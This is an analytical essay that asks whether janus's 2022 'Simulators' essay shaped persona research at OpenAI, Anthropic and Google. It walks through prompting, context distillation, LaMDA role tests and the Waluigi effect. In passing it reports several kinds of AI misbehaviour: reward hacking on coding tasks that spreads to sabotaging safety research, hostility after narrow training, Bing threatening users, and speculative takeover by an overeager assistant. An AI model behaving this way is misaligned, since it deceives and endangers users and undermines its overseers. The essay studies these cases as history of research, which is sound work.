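# Did the 2022 "Simulators" Writings Shape Persona Research at AI Labs?

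## The question and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators" on the web forum LessWrong. janus argued that a language model is a simulator and that the speakers in its text are characters it simulates. From 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published research that explains their models' behaviour in terms of "personas". In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers set out the persona selection model, a theory that closely resembles janus's.

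The similarity between the "Simulators" writings and the labs' persona research has at least three possible explanations. The labs may have taken the idea from janus and the writers around janus. Their researchers may have known it as part of the field's general background knowledge. Or they may have reached it independently by building chatbots and studying their internals. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing roughly how a chatbot is made, because the standard method gives the product a character whatever theory its makers hold.

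### From base model to chatbot

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they show a model an enormous quantity of books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations and adjust it until it predicts them well. The resulting base model needs more than grammar to predict this text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model given "What is 347 × 28?" and the first lines of a worked solution can continue correctly only if it has learned long multiplication. In another of their examples, a base model of Claude continues a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and doesn't know that he is after the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write a plausible ending like this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

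A base model does not usually answer requests. Fortune (2022) described the trouble this caused customers of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce more phrases of the same sort. This is a reasonable prediction, because many documents contain lists of similar requests with no answers.

Developers fix this by writing the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", putting the request in the user's turn, and stopping where the Assistant's turn begins. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the user asks for a one-stanza poem about how pre-trained models become helpful assistants, the Assistant writes one, and the user asks for another in Spanish. The text ends just after the Assistant's label. A base model, which has not been trained to be helpful, continues this as it would any other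 document. The most likely continuation is a stanza in Spanish, which the software returns to the user as the reply. Developers can strengthen the effect by placing a few sample conversations, in which the Assistant behaves well, before the real one.

Post-training then adjusts the replies. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers had people write examples of the desired behaviour and trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples. People then ranked several of the model's outputs, and the researchers used the rankings for further training. More methods have been developed since, but post-training still makes some replies in the Assistant's turn more probable and others less.

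The dialogue format still matters after post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no dialogue around them, the model didn't write a poem. It continued with closing brackets and file settings, as though the sentence were part of a programmer's notebook file.

### Personas, features and steering

A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can enact. The characters may be real people, fictional people or science-fiction robots, and one model can enact many of them. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the theory, compares them with Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals people can sensibly discuss although he isn't real. The Assistant is the persona whose replies developers train a chatbot's model to produce. It differs from the model much as Hamlet differs from an author, and much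 confusion about chatbots comes from treating the two as the same.

The other terms describe a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Each list gives the coordinates of a point *x* in a space of thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as sarcasm. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active.

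Researchers do not know these directions in advance, but they can find them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to approximate each list of numbers as a sum, *x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are directions from a large stock and nearly all of the amounts *a* are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers then read the passages on which a given direction is most active and name it. When a lab reports a "persona" feature, the word "persona" is therefore someone's interpretation of those passages.

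To test whether a feature affects the model's output, a researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activity, or subtracting it, and seeing how the output changes. Marks and colleagues cite earlier interpretability work in which features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm were active on passages where people display those traits. Injecting the same features made the Assistant display them too. Neither tool presupposes anything about characters, since a researcher could also use both to study grammar or geography.

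### Three accounts, four things to borrow

Direct influence means that a lab chose a question, hypothesis or method because of the earlier writings, and that without them the work would have looked different or would not have happened. Shared background means that the lab's researchers knew the earlier ideas but did not deliberately use them. Independent convergence means that a lab reached a similar idea from its own products or experiments, without relying on those writings.

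The boundaries between these accounts are not sharp. Someone who read "Simulators" in 2022 and designed an experiment three years later may not know whether the reading led to the experiment. A single paper can also fit more than one account, because an earlier text can affect quite different parts of it.

Suppose a team trains a model to write insecure code and finds that it has also become hostile in conversations unrelated to code, a real phenomenon called emergent misalignment. An earlier text might have led the team to ask whether narrow training changes a model's general character. It might have given them the hypothesis that the training changed which persona the model enacts, so that they looked for signs of a villainous one. It might have influenced only their interpretation, if someone examined a feature that the analysis had already found and saw a persona in it. Or the team might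 have taken only vocabulary from it. Shared vocabulary is the easiest influence to spot but the weakest evidence, because "persona" is an ordinary English word and a team heavily influenced by janus could write a whole paper without using "simulacrum", janus's term for a simulated character.

Citation researchers have graded influence in much this way. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their papers. The lowest rating on the five-point scale means the paper would have been very similar without the reference. The next three mean, in ascending order, that the reference led to an added sentence or so, an additional analysis, or the choice of a theory or method. The highest means it motivated the entire project. A borrowed question belongs at or near the top of this scale,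 and a borrowed hypothesis about one step lower. A borrowed interpretation would usually fall in the middle, and a borrowed word close to the bottom.

### Weighing the evidence

Intellectual historians have a strict test for influence, associated with Quentin Skinner. It requires that the later author knew the earlier text, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have developed it alone. The persona idea is very unlikely to pass, because Marks and colleagues list six earlier works that discuss it, including "Simulators" and another from 2022. Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a critique of influence-hunting in intellectual history, concluded that proof of intellectual influence is practically impossible.

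Even without proof, evidence of influence is stronger the more surprising it would be if the lab had not drawn on the earlier writings. Evidence that would be no surprise at all in that case is worth very little. The relevant facts about each lab document are whom it cites, what motive its authors state, what contact they had with the earlier writers, and whether the work needed the earlier idea.

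Citations are fairly weak evidence of influence, though they look like the strongest. Teplitskiy and colleagues had 9,380 authors rate the influence of 17,154 references, and 54% of the references received one of the two lowest grades. The authors had found about 58% of the references before the project or early in it. They found the remaining two in five, roughly, during the analysis, drafting or peer review, when it is mostly too late for a reference to shape a design. So it isn't unusual for a citation to reflect courtesy or a late literature search. The sample came from journal papers across many fields, though, and citation habits may differ in AI labs' blog posts. A pseudonymous forum essay also adds little prestige to a reference list, which removes one common reason for citing a work without having used it.

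In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues write that they "claim no originality" for the ideas, and name janus along with five other authors or groups. This establishes that others had the ideas first, but not which of those six sources Marks or either coauthor had read before forming their own view, or whether they would have held the same view without them.

Missing citations can mislead just as badly. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) examined biogeography articles to identify what had influenced them, and found that most of the influence went uncited. Some types of influential work were cited and others were not. In machine learning, forum posts are an obvious candidate for this neglect, because academic search engines tend to miss them and reviewers find them less credible than formal papers. Names can also drop out when a work is summarized.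 Anthropic's plain-language summary credits "ideas discussed by many others" and names nobody in its text, although the full post names all six works. Someone who read only the summary would find no mention of janus, and would be wrong to conclude anything from that.

Ideas also drop out of reference lists when everybody knows them. Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, made this point in a letter replying to the MacRobertses' earlier criticism of his field. He argued that nobody would discover how much Einstein mattered to science by looking only at the references in the literature of 1997, and he advised starting from the earlier work and tracing it forward. His advice is sound here too, but someone who starts from "Simulators" and looks for its influence will tend to find it, and will overlook other influences unless they look for those as well.

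Evidence of contact between people fills some of the gaps. Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis?* noted that conversations leave no references, even when they supply a researcher's best ideas. Acknowledgements sometimes record them. Marks and colleagues thank Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting that they write the post, and thank Evan Hubinger among those who commented on a draft. Hubinger is also the first author of one of the six earlier works, which makes it hard to believe that the newer document was written in complete isolation from the older discussion. But contact shows only that influence was possible. A colleague who comments on a draft may have suggested the idea years before or may have corrected two sentences. Influence can also run the other way, since the outside writers were experimenting with models that the labs had built.

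In a passage quoted by Scientific American, MacRoberts and MacRoberts wrote that the only way to know what influenced a piece of research is to stay close to the scientist at work and read the lab notebooks. Nobody can now do that for 2022, so we have to rely on testimony from the people involved. People misremember where ideas came from, and they can give others too much or too little credit. An outside writer also has as much interest in having been influential as a lab has in having been original. Even sincere testimony can leave the question of influence unanswered. Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model "a useful mental model over the past few years", which is good evidence that they were thinking this way before 2026 but no evidence about where they got the idea.

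Dates are most useful for ruling out influence. If a lab was already treating its chatbot as a character before September 2022, the essay cannot be the reason, unless its ideas had reached the lab earlier through drafts or conversation. A later date proves almost nothing on its own, particularly when both groups were working with the same kind of model. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending business that promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and described the blazer and tie it was wearing. Someone could read that and think of a character in a story without having read the essay, so two groups that spend their days reading such transcripts could easily arrive at the same idea independently.

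The most informative evidence, when available, is an experiment whose design depends on the idea. If researchers decide beforehand to look for a character and build their data and measurements around it, the idea influenced their work. If they instead run a sparse autoencoder over a model and list the features that changed most after training, they need no theory of characters, and they bring in personas only when they name the features. Even when the design does depend on the idea, janus's version may not have been the influence, because several sources could have suggested the same design.

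Hindsight makes this question harder to judge. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The company writes that the result seems "shocking and bizarre" on its surface, but the persona selection model makes it look almost natural, because the sort of person who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. Someone who has heard that explanation can easily believe that any reader of "Simulators" would have predicted the result. A prediction written before the experiment would be much better evidence, and a sign that the experimenters had read it would be better still.

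## Assistant characters at the labs before "Simulators", 2020 to August 2022

OpenAI began giving outside users access to GPT-3 in June 2020, more than two years before janus published "Simulators". Users typed a prompt, and the model continued the text. Because GPT-3 was a base model, anyone who wanted to talk to an assistant first had to write one into the prompt.

### OpenAI's ready-made assistant

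OpenAI wrote some of these documents for its customers. Twilio, a communications company, published a tutorial called *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* on 25 August 2020. It covers OpenAI's ready-made prompts and shows how to build a GPT-3 chatbot, with a sample chat about Python and web development.

OpenAI explained its chat prompt in a guide to text completion, and a Chinese website hosts a copy titled *文本补全* ("Text completion"). The prompt introduces a conversation with an AI assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". A short exchange follows, in which the human asks who is there and the AI answers that OpenAI created it. OpenAI told customers that this was all they needed for a working chatbot, but warned that without the description, the model might start to mimic the human and become sarcastic.

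According to the guide, the system "has no intrinsic identity", so the prompt has to provide one. Posing as an AI keeps the answers close to the truth, but customers could choose another identity. If they told GPT-3 to respond as a woman who works as a research biologist, it would make the sort of comments they'd expect from her. Another sample prompt features Marv, a chatbot that answers questions reluctantly. Asked how many pounds are in a kilogram, Marv complains "This again?" before giving the correct number. A few replies like this are enough to keep the model answering as Marv indefinitely.

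That is very close to treating the assistant as one character among many. The copy is undated, but it mentions training data that runs to 2021, so at least part of it is later than GPT-3's release. Twilio's tutorial shows that the practice existed in 2020, but not when the remark about identity was written. The guide gives practical advice to paying customers and cites nobody. Its advice needs no theory beyond the observation that GPT-3 continues whatever pattern it is given.

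### What GPT-3's users had worked out

Independent users were running much the same experiments. They and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used OpenAI's models, swapped techniques on blogs and social media. At least in public, some of them gave more thought than OpenAI did to why a prompt works.

In 2021 one of these users argued that predicting how a passage continues means modelling its writer's intentions, so anyone designing a prompt should think about an imaginary human writer. This did not mean treating GPT-3 itself as human, because one person would continue a text fairly consistently, whereas GPT-3's continuations looked like the work of many possible authors. A good prompt ruled out the unwanted continuations. For example, given an instruction to translate from French and then a French sentence, GPT-3 may well continue with more French, because real documents often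 do. Labelling the lines "French:" and "English:" makes a translation almost the only plausible continuation.

Naming a character in a prompt was an efficient way to rule out unwanted responses. Instead of listing the criteria for a good answer to a moral question, a user could put the question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose opinions GPT-3 had learned from its training text. A user who asked directly for thorough explanations and frank correction might get a comic dialogue in which the explainer grew more and more exasperated. Presenting the discussion as one between a teacher and a student was more reliable, because the role implies those qualities. The same user wrote of GPT-3 creating "simulations" of well-known figures.

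So the central idea and even the word were public before any of the lab papers discussed below. Those papers also predate "Simulators", but conversations like these could still have influenced them.

### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and that December the company published its first study of an assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell and colleagues wanted a general-purpose assistant aligned with human values, meaning one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They started with simple methods that could serve as a baseline for more elaborate ones, and the simplest was a prompt.

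The prompt opens with a description of an AI that tries to be polite, sophisticated, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and that doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. Fourteen invented conversations between a human and an Assistant follow. jareddk posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. "HHH" stands for helpful, honest and harmless.

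The conversations then show how this character behaves. When someone doubts whether pasta water needs salt, the Assistant suggests cooking two pots and tasting the difference. When asked about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google because its "memory is a bit hazy", then offers what it remembers and asks the human to check. It recites a Yeats poem and admits that it may have got it wrong. In one long exchange, it sounds a lot like a therapist as it helps someone who is uncomfortable with a friend's parenting. Whoever wrote these lines was writing a character, a well-read and slightly diffident person who happens to be an AI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later made this prompt central to an account of the Assistant's origins.

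Askell and colleagues explained the method in one sentence, writing that models given a suitable prompt will "take on the style and persona implicit in the prompt" and mostly continue that way. They credited the idea to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which several of them had co-written and which showed that the model could pick up a task from a few examples. They cited none of the independent writers on prompting. They also used the words "personality" and "pseudo-identity" for what an AI might have. They did not expect prompting alone to produce a fully aligned system.

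#### Training the prompt into the model

A long prompt takes up space that the conversation could use, and the model has to process it every time. Training the model further on the fourteen conversations would avoid this, but it wouldn't have the same effect as putting them in the prompt. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt will predict 64 next. If it is trained on that list instead, it will learn that such lists are common, but it won't predict that the next document begins with 64.

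Askell and colleagues got round this with a method they called context distillation. Let *C* be the prompt and *X* any other text. The new model has to predict *X* without the prompt in the same way that the original model predicts *X* with it. Training therefore minimises

*D*(*p*₀(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*_θ(*X*)),

where *p*₀ gives the original model's probabilities, *p*_θ gives those of the model in training, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

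Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes the method in more detail. The researchers put the prompt in front of a large set of texts, half from the pre-training data and half from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, with each question recast as the human's turn and a top-rated answer as the Assistant's. They ran a base model with 52 billion parameters over these texts and recorded the probabilities of its 50 most likely candidates for each next word or word fragment. Then they removed the prompt and trained models of several sizes to reproduce those probabilities. The resulting models behave roughly as if the prompt's fourteen conversations came before every text they process.

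#### What the prompt changed

To measure the prompt's effect, Askell and colleagues wrote about two hundred test cases, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply a model assigned a higher probability. The prompt improved the scores, with larger gains for larger models. Context distillation did about as well as the prompt on many but not all of the tests.

The prompt did little harm to the larger models' other abilities. It slightly reduced the accuracy of models of every size on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. It made the small models much worse at programming problems but the large ones slightly better.

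None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt shows the Assistant refusing to help with something harmful, yet larger models with the prompt also scored better on harmlessness. One explanation, in terms of personas, is that the model inferred what kind of person the Assistant is, and that such a person doesn't help with harmful things. Another is that larger models may be better at telling which of two replies belongs in a polite conversation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it compared models with and without the prompt, not the Assistant with other characters.

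The work didn't need a theory of simulated characters either. A researcher who believed only that language models continue patterns could have written the same prompt, run the same distillation and gotten the same results. "Persona" appears next to "style" in the explanation, and the experiments don't depend on the distinction.

### Google's talking mountain

Google's researchers measured how well a model stays in character. LaMDA was a family of language models built for dialogue, which Google trained on 1.56 trillion words of public conversations and web text. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) asked a LaMDA model to play a music recommendation agent and Mount Everest, which was to teach facts about itself.

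The researchers set up the Mount Everest agent with one greeting at the start of the conversation, in which LaMDA introduces itself as Mount Everest and asks what the user would like to know. They set up the music agent with a few sample exchanges. They gave the same openings to the base model and to the post-trained version, which made four agents. Paid raters held conversations with all four, about 600 turns in total. Other raters judged whether each reply was helpful and whether it sounded like something an agent in that role would say, which the paper calls role consistency.

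| Agent | Helpful replies | Replies consistent with the role |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest, base model | 18% | 85% |
| Mount Everest, after post-training | 65% | 91% |
| Music, base model | 31% | 84% |
| Music, after post-training | 57% | 89% |

Post-training made the agents much more helpful but only slightly better at staying in role, because the base model was already good at it. When the base model played a mountain and a user asked how tall it was, it bragged about being the highest peak on Earth and refused to give its height, adding, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The answer was useless but in character. The researchers called the consistency surprisingly high, given that only one line set up the role.

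LaMDA sometimes slipped into talking about Everest in the third person. Thoppilan and colleagues thought the greeting was probably too weak to stop the model from reverting to what most of its training data contains, "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". So they saw the prompt as keeping the model in a role when other speakers were more common in its training data. This is similar to the independent user's picture of many possible authors.

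LaMDA's developers also distinguished the character speaking from the program when they checked the model's factual claims. Raters did not have to verify a claim like "I baked three cakes last week", which would be absurd as a statement about the program itself, since the model might be speaking for an "improvised persona".

Google wanted to know whether one model could serve different applications, and the researchers compared their opening lines to GPT-3's prompts. They drew no general theory from the results. They discussed personality directly only as a risk, since people might attribute a personality to the system and someone might use that to deceive them.

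### Conditioning, summer 2022

The *p*₀(*X* | *C*) in Anthropic's formula is a conditional probability, the probability of a text given the prompt before it. In June 2022 Adam Jermyn based a forum post, "Conditioning Generative Models", on this idea. Jermyn asked what people could safely get from a very powerful text predictor by choosing its prompts. For instance, they might ask it to continue a document from a world in which researchers had already made AI safe. One risk is that the most likely author of such a document could be a dangerous AI, which the model would then imitate.

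This goes well beyond prompting tips. Jermyn and Hubinger both later joined Anthropic, and Jermyn co-authored Hubinger's 2023 work on the same subject, which Marks and colleagues cite. Ideas from the forums could plausibly have reached the company's later research by this route. It can't explain the fourteen conversations, which Anthropic had published six months earlier.

### One character among many?

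By August 2022 the labs were already using nearly all of the practical methods of persona work. They wrote characters into prompts, swapped one character for another, measured how long a character lasted and trained one into a model permanently. Their aims were to make products work and to test simple safety methods, and they credited GPT-3 and earlier research on dialogue. By far the best explanation is that the labs developed these methods independently of "Simulators".

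The labs had much less theory. OpenAI's guide comes closest to presenting the assistant as one character among many, with the biologist and Marv as alternatives, but its wording may date from after 2020. Thoppilan and colleagues treated roles as interchangeable without saying that an ordinary helpful chatbot is also a role. Askell and colleagues said that the prompt conveys a persona, and then trained a model to act as though the prompt were always there. They did not take the short further step of saying that the trained assistant is still a character and that the model could have played a different one. Independent users had come closer to that argument in public than any of the three labs.

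## "Simulators" and the writings around it, September 2022 to early 2023

GPT-3's independent users had mostly discussed simulated characters while explaining how to write prompts. *Simulators*, which janus published on 2 September 2022, made these characters the basis of a theory about what kind of AI system a language model is. janus wrote the essay while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and thanked eight people, including Evan Hubinger, for comments on drafts. janus had also given GPT-3 an early outline, hoping to avoid writing the essay by hand, and the published version includes some of the passages GPT-3 generated.

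janus used "GPT" for any transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) that has learned to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The essay is therefore about base models, and anyone who applies it to a finished chatbot is extending it.

### What prediction rewards

In pre-training, a model reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *q*, its penalty is −log *q*. Developers adjust the model to lower the average penalty over all their text, which is

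−E[log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)],

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *p*_θ gives the model's probabilities.

Suppose people follow a certain sentence with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives "yes" 99% receives an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty is large whenever the answer is "no". The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A perfect predictor would therefore reproduce the mistakes and hesitations of the people who wrote its training text, in the right proportions. janus called this the simulation objective.

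The essay is mainly about what happens if the penalty keeps falling. The model would have to learn every pattern in written language, including how people reason and pursue goals. janus thought users could then prompt it to produce an interactive version of any real or fictional person.

To generate text with a predictor, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. janus compared this with running the laws of physics forward. The same laws apply to any starting situation, including ones that have never occurred. Likewise, the model will continue a prompt that describes a scene found nowhere in its training data.

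The training penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. janus quoted a Reddit user who got the correct answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". On janus's account, the user had changed whose answer the model was predicting without adding to its knowledge.

The penalty doesn't reward planning ahead in the outside world either, because the training text already exists and the model's guesses never become part of it. Adam Jermyn, whose post on conditioning had come out that summer, asked in the comments whether a model might sacrifice some accuracy now to make later text easier to predict. janus replied that training gives a model no incentive to influence the text this way, but added that nobody could guarantee that a model wouldn't develop such a goal.

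### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Most AI safety theory was older than GPT-3. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had sorted possible AI systems into types that people still used. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle answers questions truthfully, a genie carries out commands, and a tool performs a specific task.

janus spent longest on agents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is an agent in this sense, and there is no need to distinguish between the program and the player. GPT-3 is different. It can write a smuggler who plans a route across several borders, but it can just as easily write the customs officer who catches him, or put both in one scene and then end the scene. The essay compares using GPT as an agent to asking an agnostic politician to endorse hardline beliefs. He could do it convincingly, and argue for the other side just as well. (That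 comparison appears to be GPT-3's own.)

Gwern Branwen, another early user of GPT-3, had suggested that people who use it long enough come to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus thought that GPT plays roles without any role-player behind them. janus argued that an agent that cared only about playing roles should want easier text to predict and should resist being switched off, and that GPT's training rewards neither.

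The other types fail to describe GPT for a similar reason. An oracle should give the right answer, whereas GPT should give a wrong one whenever the likely author of the text would be wrong. GPT behaves like a genie or a tool only when the prompt makes that the likely continuation. janus thought that researchers who tested GPT-3 on lists of questions were treating it as an oracle and underestimated it, because a different prompt might have produced much better answers.

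### Simulator and simulacrum

janus proposed separate names for two things that people were confusing. The simulator is the model, which applies the same learned rule to every text. A simulacrum is something that appears in the text when the model runs, usually a character, though it could be a thunderstorm. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course material, even though physics governed every movement of the student's pen. Yet people routinely said that GPT-3 had failed a test when one simulacrum had failed it.

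janus derived the "prediction orthogonality thesis" from this. Bostrom and others had already argued that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. janus argued that if a good enough predictor can predict agents at all, it can predict agents with any goal, and so can simulate them without sharing their goals. The simulated agents can be arbitrarily incompetent, but the model's capability limits how competent they can be. A footnote adds the important condition that the model has learned to predict and hasn't acquired some other objective during training. janus listed how to test for this condition as an open question.

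The distinction and the vocabulary were not entirely new, and janus acknowledged this. Shortly after GPT-3's release, the philosopher David Chalmers had compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents. janus also quoted Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became famous in 2022 for believing that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had described LaMDA as a system for generating chatbots, some clever and some dim, rather than as a chatbot itself. janus presented this description as confused, because Lemoine went on to call LaMDA a "hive mind" of its chatbots, but it does separate the system from its characters. A later note in *Simulators* credits an academic paper, *Social Simulacra*, as the first published work janus had seen that discussed GPT in these terms. The labs could have learned the basic distinction from any of these sources.

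In "Simulators", janus added the claim that simulation is what a base model fundamentally does, and a long argument about what follows from it. Chalmers's remark did not include that argument.

### What janus left open about post-training

The essay has very little on post-training. janus gave InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human rankings, as an example of a genie, and wrote that following instructions is only one of many patterns in human language. janus ended with a list of future topics, including how reinforcement learning from human feedback might make a model depart from the simulation objective.

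An appendix discusses image generators trained to fool a second network, which judges whether a picture is real. One trained on anime always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are difficult and a badly drawn one would reveal the picture as fake. Training judged the generator on its own pictures, so it could avoid the hard ones. janus noted that reinforcement learning also judges a model on its own outputs. That is a reason to think that post-training might not only choose among characters but also teach a model to steer conversations.

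The idea that post-training selects a character appeared in a reader's comment. The reader suggested that one "relatively benign" possibility was that such training makes particular simulacra more likely across a wide range of prompts without much changing which ones the model can produce. This is very close to the persona selection model, which came more than three years later.

janus answered that the question was a high priority and that Conjecture had a project on it, then pointed to a mathematical result. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model for good text while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. If *r*(*X*) is the reward for a text *X*, they maximise

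E[*r*(*X*)] − *β* *D*(*p*_θ ‖ *p*₀),

where *p*₀ gives the base model's probabilities, *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

*p*(*X*) ∝ *p*₀(*X*) · exp(*r*(*X*)/*β*).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. This kind of training can make a text more or less probable, but it can't produce a text to which the base model gave zero probability.

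Suppose a base model is polite in one reply out of a hundred and rude in the rest, and that politeness earns one extra point of reward. If the weight *β* is 1, the odds of a polite reply rise by a factor of about 2.7, so polite replies remain rare. If *β* is 0.001, the odds rise by a factor of *e* to the power of 1,000, and rude replies effectively disappear. janus pointed out that a paper from Anthropic used a weight of 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Developers also stop training long before the model reaches the ideal solution, so the result may depend heavily on the path training took. So janus knew the mathematics that makes selection plausible but doubted that it described what the labs were doing.

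Another reader asked what would happen when later language models were trained on text written by earlier ones. Someone, apparently janus, replied that GPTs would learn what GPTs are like and become better at recognising themselves. This is an early version of the worry that writing about AI might shape the AI systems trained on it.

### An academic paper with a similar thesis

In December 2022 Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, published "Language Models as Agent Models". He argued that a model given the beginning of a document can represent what sort of agent probably wrote it, and that this representation then influences the continuation. Critics had often argued that a model can't learn about intentions from text alone, because documents don't record what their authors wanted or believed. Andreas's answer was much the same as that of the GPT-3 user who had argued in 2021 that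 predicting a text means modelling its writer's intentions.

OpenAI researchers had come across a simple case in 2017, when they trained a network to predict Amazon reviews one character at a time and found a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. By setting that unit by hand, they could make the network write positive or negative reviews.

Andreas's paper appeared at a conference whose submissions closed in the summer, before janus published. Andreas therefore most likely reached the thesis independently, and the paper's argument rests on academic experiments that did not draw on the forum. Since at least one researcher seems to have reached the thesis independently within months of janus, it is more plausible that researchers at the labs did too.

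janus was mainly describing how generated text behaves, while Andreas claimed that the model internally represents the author's traits and that this representation affects what the model writes. The difference matters for the labs because someone looking for persona features with a sparse autoencoder is testing Andreas's claim much more directly than janus's.

### ChatGPT as a character

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most people who first tried a language model after that started with the Assistant. In January 2023 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, explained janus's theory to readers who had mostly never used a base model.

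Alexander found the distinction between simulator and character fairly dull until nostalgebraist pointed out that ChatGPT was a GPT model simulating the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". Alexander had assumed that post-training turned a simulator into something else, perhaps a good oracle or genie, but now concluded that GPT can only simulate. If raters punish it for simulating bad characters and reward it for simulating good ones, it ends up simulating a good one all the time.

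On this view, ChatGPT's statement that it is a language model is not evidence of self-knowledge. If raters had rewarded it for saying that it was Darth Vader, it would have said that instead. The statement is true only because OpenAI chose a character that resembles the real system.

Alexander also warned that although a simulator with no goals might be harmless, one that successfully simulated an agent could be as dangerous as the agent. An assistant whose overriding goal was to be helpful might take over the world to help people who didn't want its help. In February Alexander predicted that such systems would fail in human ways. For example, one with access to a gun might shoot someone because it was buggy or angry, rather than as part of a brilliant plan to conquer the world.

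This goes well beyond *Simulators*, and Alexander had no experiment to support the step from base models to ChatGPT. A model that post-training had turned into something new could produce the same conversations. Saying that ChatGPT simulates only one character is also an exaggeration, because it would write Darth Vader's lines for anyone who asked. The character's name came from Anthropic's work, and Alexander guessed that OpenAI had aimed for something similar.

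Still, this was the version many people read. At about the same time, a software developer who had been sending the original to friends decided it was too dense to spread and wrote a simpler version, while also recommending Alexander's. From then on, a lab researcher could easily have absorbed the idea without reading janus's essay. This strengthens the case for shared background and makes direct influence harder to trace.

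### The Waluigi effect

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some users. The next month Cleo Nardo offered an explanation in the LessWrong post "The Waluigi Effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a good property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite.

The argument is partly that specifying a polite, honest, law-abiding assistant takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite takes very little more, because most of the description can be reused with the traits reversed. It is also that a rule can be evidence of the behavior it forbids. A town that bans motorcycle gangs probably has some, and a character emphatically described as someone who would never lie may well be in a story where they do. The model's training data also includes a great deal of fiction,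 in which many heroes turn out to be villains.

In the most distinctive part of the argument, Nardo pictured the model as simulating a mixture of a sincere assistant (the "luigi") and an impostor who is waiting for the right moment (the "waluigi"). A few polite replies are consistent with both, since impostors are polite too, but a single hostile reply rules out the sincere assistant. Because the change goes only one way, Nardo expected conversations to drift towards the waluigi and stay there.

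Some arithmetic shows where this goes too far. Suppose the model starts with a 10% probability that the character is an impostor, who gives a polite reply 95% of the time, while the genuine character is always polite. After twenty polite replies, the probability has fallen to about 4%, because an impostor would probably have given a hostile reply by then. One hostile reply would raise it to 100%, where it would stay. But if the model is a mixture of this kind, no more than 10% of conversations will ever turn hostile, however long they last. For the drift to be common, the model must assign impostors a high probability from the start, users must push it toward hostility, or its predictions must depart from the ideal mixture.

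The post nonetheless added to the simulator idea a specific mechanism by which training for good behaviour could make bad behaviour easier to reach. Readers later asked whether it had predicted emergent misalignment. One admirer of *Simulators* wrongly credited the post to janus in a review. If people on the same forum confused these writers, a lab researcher who remembers getting an idea "from janus" might also be wrong about the source.

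### Objections and replies

The discussion under janus's essay went on for years. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, safety researchers at DeepMind, joined it, so the essay had readers in at least one major lab. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote the most substantial criticism more than a year after publication.

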